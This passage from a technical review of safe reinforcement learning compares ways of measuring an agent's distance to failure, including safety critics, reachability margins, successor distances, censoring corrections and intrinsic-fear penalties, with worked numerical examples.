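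Kubota, Takahashi and Saito (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring*, formally state the assumption that the time of the event and the time of the cut-off are independent, given the recorded context and action. They study the opposite mistake, treating each cut-off as the event itself. If the true chance of surviving to some time is 0.8 and half the records end before then for unrelated reasons, this mistake gives an estimate of 0.4. Their correction divides by the share of records still under observation. For the original ten visits, dividing the four survivors by 0.6 gives 6.7 survivors out of ten, so the failure rate is again 0.33.

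Such weights could help with interventions if the recorded state included whatever prompted the supervisor to step in. But the weights become large where interventions are common, and Kubota and colleagues show that this makes the estimate noisy. If the supervisor always steps in at a certain state, there are no unassisted outcomes to weight more heavily.

It is sensible to record why each episode ended. The program can then count interventions as failures, which gives a cautious estimate of 0.60 in the example. A safety filter that changes an action and lets the episode continue needs different treatment, because the step counts then describe the policy and the filter together. If the filter has always pulled a robot back from a cliff edge, the edge will look harmless in the record, and the estimate will be badly wrong once someone switches the filter off.

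### When failures become rare

As an agent improves, failures become rare in its training data, and the network may forget them. Lipton and colleagues, who train a fear model, and Ju and colleagues, who train a critic, counter this by drawing a fixed share of each training batch from a separate buffer of unsafe examples.

The fixed share also changes the probabilities the network learns. Suppose 1% of recorded states are unsafe, meaning that a failure followed within the horizon, but unsafe states make up half of each batch. The odds of failure in the training data are then 99 times too high. If a state's true chance of failure is 2%, the best prediction on these batches is 67%. If four fifths of each batch came from the unsafe buffer, it would be 89%.

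Ju and colleagues write that replaying unsafe examples helps to maintain calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. This may be true in the sense that the network continues to detect old dangers. But their training procedure does not correct for the sampling ratio, so the network's outputs should not be read as real failure rates.

If the original proportions are known, the program can correct its predictions by dividing the predicted odds by 99. Alternatively, it can weight each example in the loss, by 0.02 for unsafe states and 1.98 for safe ones, but this removes most of the extra influence the buffers gave to failures. Some uses need no correction, because the distortion doesn't change the ranking of states. For example, an engineer who tunes a warning threshold by trial and error will compensate for the distortion in the process. But a rule such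 as "keep the chance of a fall below 1%" needs the corrected probability.

Even the corrected number may be out of date, because the unsafe buffer contains falls from earlier policies, including falls on obstacles that the robot has since learned to step over. Comparing predictions with recent episodes, in their natural proportions, would reveal this but requires a lot of data. If the predicted risk is 1%, an evaluator needs about 1,000 separate episodes to expect ten failures.

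## How do step counts relate to failure probabilities and physical distances?

Many safe reinforcement learning methods estimate the probability of failure, or how close the agent will come to an unsafe state in physical units, rather than T, the number of steps until it reaches one. The usual probability estimate summarizes T, so one can partly translate between them. Physical distance and T each contain information the other lacks.

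### Fitting T between 0 and 1

T is awkward to learn directly, because it is infinite for every state from which the agent never fails. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a function that avoids this problem in deterministic systems, where each action has only one possible result. They call it the constraint decay function:

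F(s) = γᵀ

With γ = 0.99, F is 1 in an unsafe state, 0.99 one step before it, 0.904 ten steps before it, and 0 if the agent never fails.

Each state's value follows from the value of the next state, s′. Let c(s) be 1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. If s is unsafe, T is 0, so F(s) is 1. If it isn't, the failure is one step further from s than from s′, so F(s) = γF(s′). One equation covers both cases:

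F(s) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ · F(s′)

A program can therefore learn F from single moves by bootstrapping. Applying the equation to every state shrinks the largest possible error to γ times its previous size. Such an update is called a contraction, and repeating it is guaranteed to settle on a single answer. The plain count has no such guarantee. For a parked car, whose state never changes, the rule T(s) = 1 + T(s′) would make the program add 1 forever.

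The formula T = log F / log γ converts F back to a step count, but the result is precise only near a failure. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in F shifts the count by about one step when failure is ten steps away, but by 22 steps when it changes F from 0.05 to 0.04. The same error can change F from 0.01, which means that failure is 458 steps away, to 0, which means that it never comes. A learned F is therefore better for warning of imminent failure than for proving that a state is safe in the long run.

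A related quantity is the cost value function, the discounted sum of all future costs. If the episode ends at the first failure, the sum has only one term and equals γᵀ. If the episode continues, later violations add to it. Suppose one car will cross a lane marking on its next step and return at once, while another will cross in 100 steps and stay across. With γ = 0.99, the sum is 0.99 for the first car and 36.6 for the second, although the second car's violation is much further away. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a version of this sum in which deeper violations also count for more, so it combines severity, duration and timing. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) show in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the two functions are zero in exactly the same states, those from which the policy never fails.

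### A probability with a deadline

When outcomes are random, T is random too, and the decay function naturally extends to its average, E[γᵀ]. A safety critic estimates this average. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trained such a critic to predict whether a simulated robot would fall or drop an object after a given action. The critic's target adds up γᵏ for every future step k at which the robot is in an unsafe state. Since the episode ends at the first failure, the sum has at most one term and equals γᵀ. The update rule is the equation for F with an average over the possible next states.

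According to Yang and colleagues, the critic estimates failure probabilities in random systems, while the decay function identifies the states that never lead to failure in deterministic systems.

If γ were 1, the critic would estimate the probability of ever failing, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) notes for episodes that end at failure. With a smaller γ, it estimates the probability of failing before a random deadline, as if a biased coin tossed after every step ended the episode with probability 1 − γ. The agent reaches a failure T steps ahead only if none of T tosses ends the episode, which has probability γᵀ. When γ is 0.99, the coin ends the episode after 100 tosses on average. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar pair of interpretations, one based on a hitting time and one on a random horizon, for a function that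 rewards reaching a safe region early.

Discounting changes what a risk limit means, because later failures count for less. Srinivasan and colleagues reject actions whose critic value is too high. If the limit were 0.1 and γ were 0.99, an action certain to cause a failure 230 steps later would pass, because its value is only 0.99^230 ≈ 0.099. It would therefore be misleading to describe the limit as allowing at most a 10% chance of failure.

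### What the average loses

The critic's value is a weighted sum over the whole distribution of T:

E[γᵀ] = Σ γᵏ P(T = k),  for k = 0, 1, 2, …

Very different distributions can have the same sum. All three agents in this table have a critic value of 0.50 when γ is 0.99.

| When the agent fails | Within 10 steps | Within 100 steps | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at step 69 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
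| At the next step with probability 50.5%, otherwise never | 50.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| With a hazard of 1.01% at every step | 9.7% | 63.8% | 100% |

The agent in the first row may have time to plan another route, but the agent in the second row has to react immediately. The critic's output does not show this difference. The steps-to-cost model of Mani and colleagues would, although with a horizon of 40 steps it would label the first agent safe.

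Given the full distribution, one can calculate the critic's value for any γ. Recovering the distribution from critic values requires several critics, and in principle the values of E[γᵀ] for all γ between 0 and 1 determine it completely. In practice, even one extra critic with γ = 0.9 would help distinguish the three agents, giving them scores of 0.0007, 0.45 and 0.08. An engineer who already trains a safety critic could therefore separate urgent from distant risks by training a second one with a lower γ.

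### A lower bound on the mean

One can also use the critic's value to put a lower bound on the average time to failure. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, do so for a method that trains a safety filter inside a learned model of the environment. The filter receives a reward of 1 for every step without a failure. A failure ends the episode with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 points when γ is 0.99. If the failure comes after T steps, the discounted rewards before it add up to (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), and the discounted penalty is γᵀ/(1 − γ). The total is

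G = (1 − 2γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

The total ranges from −100 for an immediate failure to 100 for no failure. If Q is the average total, then E[γᵀ] = (1 − (1 − γ)Q)/2, so the function that Eisele and colleagues learn is a safety critic on a different scale.

The bound follows from Jensen's inequality. On a curve that bends upwards, the average height of several points is at least the height of the curve at their average position. The curve γˣ bends upwards, so

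E[γᵀ] ≥ γ^(E[T])

Taking logarithms and dividing by log γ, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

E[T] ≥ log E[γᵀ] / log γ

If E[γᵀ] is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, the mean time to failure is at least 69 steps. The three agents in the table have means of 69, infinity and 99 steps, so the bound is exact only for the agent with a fixed failure time.

A high mean is little comfort to the second agent, which has an infinite mean and an even chance of failing at once. For a warning system, a bound on early failure would be more useful. Any failure within k steps contributes at least γᵏ to the average, so Markov's inequality gives

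P(T ≤ k) ≤ E[γᵀ] / γᵏ

With γ = 0.99, a critic value of 0.01 means the chance of failing within 40 steps is at most 1.5%. A value of 0.5 means only that the chance of failing within ten steps is at most 55%, which is not far above the second agent's true risk.

Both inequalities hold for the exact average, but a trained network only estimates it. Eisele and colleagues also count entering a region where the learned model is uncertain as a failure, so their T is often shorter than the time to a real fall or collision. This makes the bound more cautious as long as the model is accurate elsewhere. The choice of γ seems to matter little, at least in a simple task. On a version of Cart-Pole in which the cart must also reach a goal, failures and rewards did not differ significantly between γ values of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995.

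### The share of the future that survives

Li and colleagues use a nearly complementary quantity. Their method's only failure signal is the end of an episode. Their agents learn to reach goals by relabelling visited states as goals. An established version of this approach gives every recorded future the same total weight, regardless of its length. An action that leads to a goal and then a fall can therefore look as good as one that leads to the goal and then a long, stable walk.

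To restore the difference, Li and colleagues estimate what they call survival mass. The program picks a future step h at random, with probability (1 − γ)γʰ⁻¹, and the survival mass is the chance that this step comes before the failure:

Z = Σ (1 − γ)γʰ⁻¹ P(T > h),  for h = 1, 2, 3, …

If T is known, the steps before the failure are 1 to T − 1, and their probabilities add up to 1 − γᵀ⁻¹. Averaging over T gives

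Z = 1 − E[γᵀ⁻¹]

For a state that is not yet unsafe, the survival mass equals 1 − E[γᵀ]/γ, or 1 − E[γᵀ⁻¹]. With γ = 0.99, a critic value of 0.5 corresponds to a survival mass of 0.495. The exponent is T − 1 because the sum counts only valid future states. An agent that fails on its next step has no valid future states, so its survival mass is 0.

A safety critic and a survival-mass network therefore estimate the same information about T. The critic of Srinivasan and colleagues learns it by bootstrapping from its own predictions, whereas Li and colleagues draw a random step for each example and label the example by whether the agent survived past that step. Labeling examples this way prevents errors from spreading between states, but it makes the method more vulnerable to time limits. For a state five steps before the limit, 95% of the random steps lie beyond the end of the record and count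 as survived.

### How close the agent will come

None of these quantities contains a physical distance. Control engineers describe distance with a margin function, g(s), which is typically the signed distance to the unsafe set. It is positive outside the set, zero on its edge and negative inside, though some papers reverse the signs. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) gives the example of a particle that always moves upwards and can steer only sideways. The particle has to avoid several boxes and stay inside a rectangle, and its margin depends on whichever of these limits it is closest to breaking.

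The current margin and the agent's top speed together give a minimum for T, as the distance to water did in the island example. But the margin doesn't show whether the agent can avoid an obstacle, which for the particle depends on how quickly it can move sideways.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory, takes the future into account. It looks for the smallest margin along a trajectory, assuming that the agent follows the policy that keeps this smallest margin as large as possible. *CrossSafe* (2026), which applies the technique to safety filters for different robots, states it in a form equivalent to

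V(s) = max over policies of [ min over t ≥ 0 of g(sₜ) ]

If V is negative, no policy can prevent a failure. If V is positive, it is the distance the agent can keep from the unsafe set at its closest approach.

To see what this adds to a step count, suppose a stop line replaces the wall in the car example from the beginning, so a car can end up past the line. Each car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and takes ten steps per second.

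| Distance to the line | Speed | T | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 20 m/s | 6 | −15 m |
| 41.25 m | 30 m/s | 19 | −15 m |
| 30 m | 20 m/s | infinite | 5 m |
| 5 m | stationary | infinite | 5 m |
| 10 m | stationary | infinite | 10 m |

T is infinite for the last three cars, but V shows that two of them get within five metres of the line. V gives the closest approach but not its timing, so it is the same for the first two cars, although one crosses the line more than a second before the other. It is also the same for the car that stops five metres short after two and a half seconds and the car that is already there.

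An agent can therefore learn about near misses from a margin. The robot on the cliff edge has only "no failure" labels, but the margin would show how close it came to falling. However, the program needs a measurement at every step, and someone has to define it. This is easy for a car near a wall, but it's less clear how to measure how far a robot hand is from dropping a pen.

The margin is often not a distance in metres. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a humanoid robot's balance by its height and body orientation. For avoiding a moving ball, it adds a contact signal and a rescaled distance that stops changing once the ball is far enough away. The overall margin is the worst of these values. Its sign still separates safe from unsafe states, but the same value can come from a tilting body or an approaching ball.

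### What the discount does to a margin

Exact methods for calculating V usually divide the state space into a grid, and Hsu and colleagues put their practical limit at about five continuous state variables. For larger systems, researchers turn to reinforcement learning, which needs a recursion. In a deterministic system, the worst margin from here on is either the present one or the worst one that follows:

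V(s) = min { g(s), max over actions of V(s′) }

Unlike the equation for F, the equation for V is not a contraction. For a parked car ten metres from the line that can only stay there, it becomes V = min{10, V}, which is true for every V up to 10. So if the program starts with a wrong estimate of −3, it will never correct it.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a discount:

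V(s) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min { g(s), max over actions of V(s′) }

We can reuse the coin from the safety critic. With probability 1 − γ the episode ends and only the present margin counts; otherwise the episode continues. For the parked car, V = 10 is now the only solution, and a program that starts at V = −3 will gradually approach it.

The discount can make a doomed state look safe. Suppose a robot moves one metre per step towards a line and can't stop until it is one metre past it. The true V is −1 during the whole approach. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value is −0.47 ten steps before the failure, but slightly above zero 14 steps before. With γ = 0.999, the sign changes 45 steps before the failure. How early the discounted value turns negative therefore depends on γ and on the size of the margins along the way. Hsu and colleagues propose a discounted recursion for reaching a target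 while avoiding failure, and they prove that its errors are always on the cautious side. They point out that the earlier safety-only version lacks this guarantee.

A common remedy is to raise γ towards 1 during training. The solution then approaches the true V, but the contraction weakens. Chen and colleagues separate these effects, using one parameter to control how far their method looks ahead and another to keep the update a contraction. The method takes the worst signal over a random number of steps. It includes the network's estimate of the remaining future only some of the time, and less often the further it has looked ahead. On simulated and real humanoids, this produced more accurate margins and safe boundaries than one-step updates did. Since V contains no timing information, they had to measure separately how early its warnings came.

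Other recent work changes the equation itself:

- *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) offers an optional discount on each future margin. This keeps the sign correct, but with γ = 0.99, a clearance of ten metres 100 steps ahead counts as only 3.7 metres.
- *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a discounted update that leaves the boundary between safe and unsafe states where it was.
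- *Contract2Reach* (2026) does without a discount. Its contraction comes from dividing the original equation into discrete steps, and its solution converges to the original V.

In October 2026, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, generalised the recursion to include the agent's task. Leaving out the hostile disturbances that they also consider, it is

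Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · min { r, g(s) } + γ · min { r + E[max Q(s′, a′)], Q_safe(s, a) }

where r is the reward for the present step, the inner maximum is over the next action a′, and Q_safe is the discounted safety value of the agent's current policy. The safety value acts as a cap: once the expected reward exceeds it, more reward no longer makes an action more attractive, but more safety does. The program learns both functions together and updates the safety value faster, because each depends on the other. In simulated control tasks, the trained agents had almost no safety violations.

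The cap compares rewards with margins, so the designer has to choose a scale for the margin. Multiplying the margin by ten would raise the cap in safe states and let the agent pursue rewards closer to danger. The joint value is also hard to interpret as the distance to an unsafe state, because it mainly reflects expected reward in some states and a rescaled margin in others, so a warning would have to come from the separate safety value.

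## What does distance to failure mean when outcomes are random?

A walking robot may slip on a patch of ice on one run and stay upright on the next, even with the same starting state and policy. T, the number of steps to failure, is small on the first run and infinite on the second. Any single figure for the distance to failure must therefore summarise the distribution of T, and the choice of summary can change which of two states counts as more dangerous.

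Consider two states. In state A, the agent has a 10% chance of failing at the next step, and if it survives that step it never fails. In state B, it always fails in exactly ten steps. The agent's choices make no difference in either state, so it doesn't matter whose behaviour T describes.

| Measure | State A | State B | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible path to failure | 1 step | 10 steps | A |
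| Mean number of steps | infinite | 10 steps | B |
| Mean over the runs that fail | 1 step | 10 steps | A |
| Chance of failing within 5 steps | 0.10 | 0 | A |
| Chance of failing within 20 steps | 0.10 | 1 | B |
| E[γᵀ] with γ = 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.35 | B |
| E[γᵀ] with γ = 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.03 | A |

Either ranking can be right, depending on the decision. A driver choosing between a road to A and a road to B should take the road to A, which is safe nine times in ten. But if a technician is watching two robots, one in each state, and can rescue only one at a time, the technician should go to the robot in A first, because the one in B can wait.

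### The shortest possible path

The most cautious measure is the smallest number of steps in which a failure could happen. *Learning the Minimum Action Distance* (Steccanella, Evans and colleagues, 2025) defines this distance for any two states as the fewest actions that lead from one to the other with a probability above zero, and uses it to help agents reach goals. The distance doesn't depend on how likely the path is, so it stays the same if the ice becomes more slippery, as long as a slip was already possible. A program can learn it from recorded states alone, because whenever a run goes from one state to another in k steps, the minimum is at most k.

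Both advantages become drawbacks when the target is a failure. State A would still count as one step from failure if the chance of failing were one in a billion. The upper bounds also depend on the amount of data, since a new run can only lower them. An agent that has been in A ten times has a 35% chance of never having failed there, in which case its records give no bound.

In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) apply the same all-or-nothing test to actions. They call an action unsafe if there is any chance that the next state is unsafe, and they acknowledge that this is conservative. In return, they can guarantee that the policy always prefers a safe action while the network's parameters stay within a region that their method finds. The method keeps the parameters in that region as the agent learns a new task. On a small frozen-lake grid, the updated agents still avoided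 every hole in the original task, whereas ordinary retraining left only 10% of runs safe.

The guarantee requires a finite number of states and at least one safe action wherever an unsafe one exists. The second condition rules out dead ends, which the test can't detect early because it checks only one step ahead. The test would not flag B until the last step, when every action is unsafe.

The condition also fails when noise has no upper limit. If the strength of wind gusts follows a normal distribution, a gust of any strength is possible. The wind could then blow a drone into a wall from anywhere in the room, so every action in every state would count as unsafe.

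### Averages

The mean number of steps to failure takes probabilities into account. In a footnote, Lipton and colleagues define distance in random environments as the "minimum mean passing time", the average number of steps to failure under the policy that makes this average smallest. But any chance of never failing makes the mean infinite. The mean is therefore infinite both for A and for a state with no danger, and for a well-trained agent most states are probably like one of these two.

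Their fear model avoids this problem because they train it to predict the probability of a catastrophe within k steps instead. With k set to 5, neither A nor B is a danger state under the footnote's definition, but a perfect fear model would output 0.10 for A.

Another way to keep the average finite is to count only the runs that reach the target, as the *dynamical distance* used in *Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* (2021) does. By this measure, A is one step from failure even though nine runs in ten never fail, and it would still be one step away if failures were a billion times rarer. Dynamical distance measures only how soon failure happens in the runs that fail, so it is useful only alongside the probability of failure.

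Capping T at a horizon uses all the runs. With a cap of 40 steps, the mean is 36.1 for A and 10 for B. However, the ranking depends on the cap. A is closer to failure for caps from 2 to 10, the two states tie at 11, and B is closer for caps of 12 or more.

### Deadlines and discounts

The probability of failing by a deadline is probably the easiest measure to explain to someone who has to set a limit on risk. The fear model and the receding-horizon critic for walking robots both estimate it. Its drawback is the sharp cut-off. B's risk is 0 with a deadline of nine steps and 1 with a deadline of ten. The measure also treats all failures within the deadline as equal, however soon they happen.

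Safety critics estimate E[γᵀ], the probability of failing before a random deadline that is on average 10 steps away for γ = 0.9 and 3.3 steps away for γ = 0.7. Shortening the deadline greatly reduces the value for B but hardly affects A, where any failure happens on the next step. The two values are equal when 0.1γ = γ¹⁰, or γ is about 0.77. An engineer who lowers γ from 0.9 to 0.7 to make training more stable would therefore also reverse the critic's ranking of A and B.

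### Successor distance

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, proposed a measure for random environments called the successor distance. It was meant for reaching goals, but one can apply it to failures as well. For a state s and a goal g, it is equivalent to

d(s, g) = min over policies of −log E[γᵀ]

where T is now the number of steps from s to g.

Their definition starts from a different formula. Suppose the agent stops with probability 1 − γ before every step, including the first. Let p(g | s) be the chance that an agent starting at s is at g when it stops. For a given policy, the distance is the logarithm of p(g | g) / p(g | s). To stop at g, the agent must first reach g without stopping earlier, which has probability E[γᵀ]. From then on, its chance of stopping at g is p(g | g), the same as if it had started there. So p(g | s) = E[γᵀ] · p(g | g), and the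 ratio is 1/E[γᵀ].

Dividing by log(1/γ) converts the result to steps. (The main text of the paper leaves out this factor when it equates the distance with the number of steps in a special case, but the worked examples include it.) B is ten steps from failure for every γ. The distance for A is

1 + log 10 / log(1/γ)

which is 22.9 steps at γ = 0.9 and 7.5 at γ = 0.7. The 1 is the single step to the failure, and the other term converts the 10% probability into extra steps. γ therefore acts as an exchange rate between "unlikely" and "far away". At γ = 0.99, the same 10% adds 229 steps.

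Measured in steps, the successor distance lies between the shortest path and the mean. It approaches the shortest path as γ falls towards 0 and the mean as γ rises towards 1. For A, it can therefore be anything from 1 to infinity. A failure in A comes after one step or not at all, so 22.9 should not be read as a forecast.

*Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor distance as the expected number of steps, which is wrong for A. The paper uses this distance for exploration, rewarding an agent for reaching states far from those it has already visited in the episode. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses it the same way for teams of agents. The difference is fairly harmless in exploration, where an overestimate only sends an agent somewhere less novel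 than expected, but in a warning system an overestimate could hide a danger one step away.

### Shortcuts through a waypoint

Myers and colleagues wanted a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality even when outcomes are random:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

The distance from s to g is never more than the distance by way of a third state, w. So a program that has recorded one run from s to w and another from w to g can put an upper limit on the distance from s to g without having recorded a run over the whole route.

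A distance with this property is called a quasimetric if it is also zero from a state to itself and positive between different states. The distance from one state to another can differ from the distance back, as it should when sliding down a mountain is easier than climbing it.

Myers and colleagues say that earlier measures of this kind break the triangle inequality in random environments. This is true of the mean number of steps over successful runs. Suppose that an agent at s moves to w in one step with probability 0.1, then to g in one more step. Otherwise, it reaches g by a 100-step route that avoids w. Counting only the runs that reach their target, w is one step from s and g is one step from w. The triangle inequality would therefore put g at most two steps from s, but the mean is 90.2.

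*Adjacency constraint for efficient hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2021) identifies the minimum mean as a quasimetric, so it satisfies the triangle inequality. Its weakness is that it can be infinite.

The inequality for the successor distance follows from a simple argument. Let the agent follow the best policy for reaching w and then switch to the best policy for reaching g. The discounted values of the two stages multiply, and the best policy for going straight to g does at least as well:

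max E[γᵀ from s to g] ≥ max E[γᵀ from s to w] · max E[γᵀ from w to g]

Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum and reverses the inequality.

The theorem is correct, but its printed proof has two flaws. It swaps the names of the two policies halfway through a lemma, which is harmless because the lemma holds for any pair. The proof of the theorem then applies the lemma to one policy at a time, but the lemma compares only the best policies, and the step can fail for a single policy. Writing the distance as −log max E[γᵀ] fixes this step.

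To learn the distance, a program picks a state and trains a network to tell a later state in the same run from states in other runs. The network scores each candidate with a term for that candidate minus the distance to it from the first state, and the network's architecture forces this distance to obey the triangle inequality. In the two largest ant mazes, the resulting policies reached 68% and 75% of their goals, compared with 49% and 54% for a method that learned from similar comparisons without the constraint.

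### One target instead of many

Those mazes have many possible goals, so there are many routes to combine. A safety estimate has one target, the unsafe set, and needs only one number for each state. The triangle inequality also requires distances between ordinary states, which a safety estimate does not include. It could still relate each state to the next one, but bootstrapping already does that with an exact equation.

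The inequality could still help when a robot has a lot of data about ordinary movement and very little about failures. If w is at most five steps from s, and failure is at most three steps from w, then failure is at most eight steps from s, even if no recorded run went from s to a failure. An upper limit on the distance can reveal a danger, but it can't show that a state is safe.

The distances also depend on the policy. With a minimum over policies, the eight steps apply to an agent that heads for the failure as directly as it can. The inequality also holds for a fixed policy, which is closer to what a warning system needs. A distance learned from recorded runs describes the behaviour that produced them.

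The inequality also doesn't make distances accurate, since it would still hold if every distance were doubled. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) presents it as a way to limit which functions a network can learn. *NFTR* (2026), which is about choosing intermediate goals, relies on the inequality whether or not the program recovers the true distances. The inequality may be enough to compare detours, but a robot that has to brake needs distances that are roughly right.

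When several states are unsafe, the smallest successor distance to any one of them can overstate the distance to failure. In one of Myers and colleagues' worked examples, a state leads to either of two others, each with probability 0.5. With γ = 0.9, each of the two is 7.6 steps away by the successor distance. If both are unsafe, the agent is certain to fail after one step, but the smallest distance is still 7.6 steps. With 100 equally likely unsafe states instead of two, the smallest distance would be 44.7 steps.

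The program should therefore treat all unsafe states as a single target, as the definition of T does. This also helps when states are continuous, a case the proofs do not cover, because the chance of reaching one exact position may be zero even when the chance of hitting the wall somewhere is high.

### When no state is completely safe

In a deterministic system, a state is either in a policy's feasible set, where T is infinite, or outside it. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) argue in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that in a random system, whether a state is safe becomes a matter of probability. They define φ(s) as the probability that an agent starting at s ever enters an unsafe state, which is 0.1 for A and 1 for B. They consider it too conservative to be practical to accept only states where φ is zero, since even the best policy may have some chance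 of failing from much of the state space.

The method calculates φ for a safest policy and uses 1 − φ as a degree of membership to weight two goals in training. If φ is 0.1, 90% of the weight goes to earning reward while keeping expected violations at zero, and 10% goes to reducing violations that may be unavoidable.

Ganai and colleagues prove that, for a given policy,

φ(s) = max { 1[s is unsafe], E[φ(s′)] }

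where s′ is the next state. This equation has the same problem as the undiscounted margin, because a wrong answer can satisfy it too. For example, φ = 1 in every state is always a solution. In training, they therefore multiply φ(s′) by γ, and the result is E[γᵀ] again. With γ = 0.99, B gets 0.90 instead of 1, which makes little difference. But a state that is certain to lead to a failure in 200 steps gets only 0.13, so 87% of the weight goes to reward.

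In simulated tasks with robots and drones, they report that their method had the best overall balance of reward and violations. On a task of pressing buttons among moving obstacles, an earlier method designed for deterministic systems earned slightly more reward but had more than three times as many violations. The earlier method still had many violations when given φ, because it minimised the worst future violation instead of the total cost, so φ alone doesn't explain the improvement.

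φ stops being useful if the risk never falls to zero. Suppose a drone acts ten times a second and has at least a one-in-a-million chance of crashing at every step. Even at that minimum risk, it would crash about once every 28 hours on average, and over an unlimited time it is certain to crash. φ is therefore 1 in every state, whether the drone is in the middle of the room or next to the wall. Counting only crashes before a deadline, or discounting later crashes, avoids this problem.

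Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, measure how quickly the chance of survival declines in the long run. If the probability of surviving n steps falls roughly in proportion to Λⁿ, they look for emergency controls that maximize Λ under the worst choice of ordinary controls. For a drone that faces the same risk at every step, a Λ of 0.99 means a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps, and a Λ of 0.999 means a 90% chance.

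Λ describes a policy rather than a state. Lin and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any safe state to any other, so the long-run rate is the same wherever it starts. This assumption excludes A, where surviving one step leads to permanent safety. Λ also can't be used to detect that a drone is drifting towards a wall. The method calculates a second quantity for each state, based on the agent's chances of long-term survival from there, and uses it to train the ordinary controls.

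### Randomness or ignorance?

All these measures treat the probabilities as known. Suppose one agent has been in A 10,000 times and failed 1,000 times, while another has been there ten times and failed once. A steps-to-cost model that fits either record perfectly has the same softmax output, 0.10 for "one step" and 0.90 for "no failure", although the estimate from 10,000 visits is far more reliable than the one from ten.

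Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world, and epistemic uncertainty is ignorance due to a lack of data. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. The two can look identical at first. Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of slipping each time it crosses a patch of ice, and a bridge has a 10% chance of being broken. If the robot crosses each of them 20 times, it has an 88% chance of slipping at least once on the ice. Its risk on the bridge is still 10%, because a bridge that holds once will hold every time, assuming it doesn't wear out.

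Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, argue that a single probability distribution cannot express ignorance. Their method predicts a credal set, a set of all the distributions that are plausible given the data. It first adds up the training examples that resemble the new case, with closer matches counting for more. It then keeps every distribution p that satisfies

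KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ log(1/α) / e

Here p̂ contains the frequencies among the similar examples, e is the total weight of those examples, and α is a threshold for plausibility. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. The set is larger when there is less evidence.

The table applies this rule to plain counts, with α = 0.15, which gives ranges close to conventional 95% intervals.

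| Visits | Failures | Plausible chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9.4% to 10.6% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.6% to 37% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% to 17% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% to 100% |

A softmax would output a single distribution even in the last row, and it might put nearly all the probability on "no failure".

If this method were used for step counts, counting every labelled state before a crash as separate evidence would make the ranges far too narrow. The method also measures similarity by the network's internal features. If those features are nearly the same for ice and wet tarmac, a thousand safe crossings of the tarmac would count as evidence about the ice.

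Löhr and colleagues assume the least favourable distribution in the set, then choose the prediction that keeps the largest losses low. They report that this avoided catastrophic decisions in classification and reinforcement learning while reducing average performance only slightly.

Some of the methods in earlier sections also respond to ignorance, for example by giving more weight to the most pessimistic of several networks' estimates, but they combine it with everything else into a single cautious number. That number may be enough to decide whether to brake, but it doesn't show how much of the estimate is due to ignorance, and so whether more data would help. In A, collecting more data would also mean more failures. If the second agent's guess of 10% is right, matching the first agent's record would take another 9,990 visits and about 999 more failures.

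## Does it help to penalise an agent for being close to failure?

The most direct way to use an estimate of closeness to failure is to subtract it from the reward. Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, did this with their fear model, the network that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within k steps. (The final version of the paper appeared in 2018.)

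Lipton and colleagues wanted to stop deep Q-networks from forgetting catastrophes and then repeating them, a cycle they call the Sisyphean curse. A deep Q-network estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Lipton and colleagues found that replaying failures to the network more often did not improve on the ordinary network.

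### The altered target

After each move, the program adjusts Q(s, a) towards a target, which is normally the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Intrinsic fear subtracts a penalty:

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

s′ is the next state, F(s′) is the fear model's output, and the fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. The 2016 paper omits γ from this line. If the move ends in a catastrophe, the target is r − λ. With a fear factor of 40, moving into a state with a predicted danger of 0.5 lowers the target by 20 points, even if the agent has not had a catastrophe for a long time.

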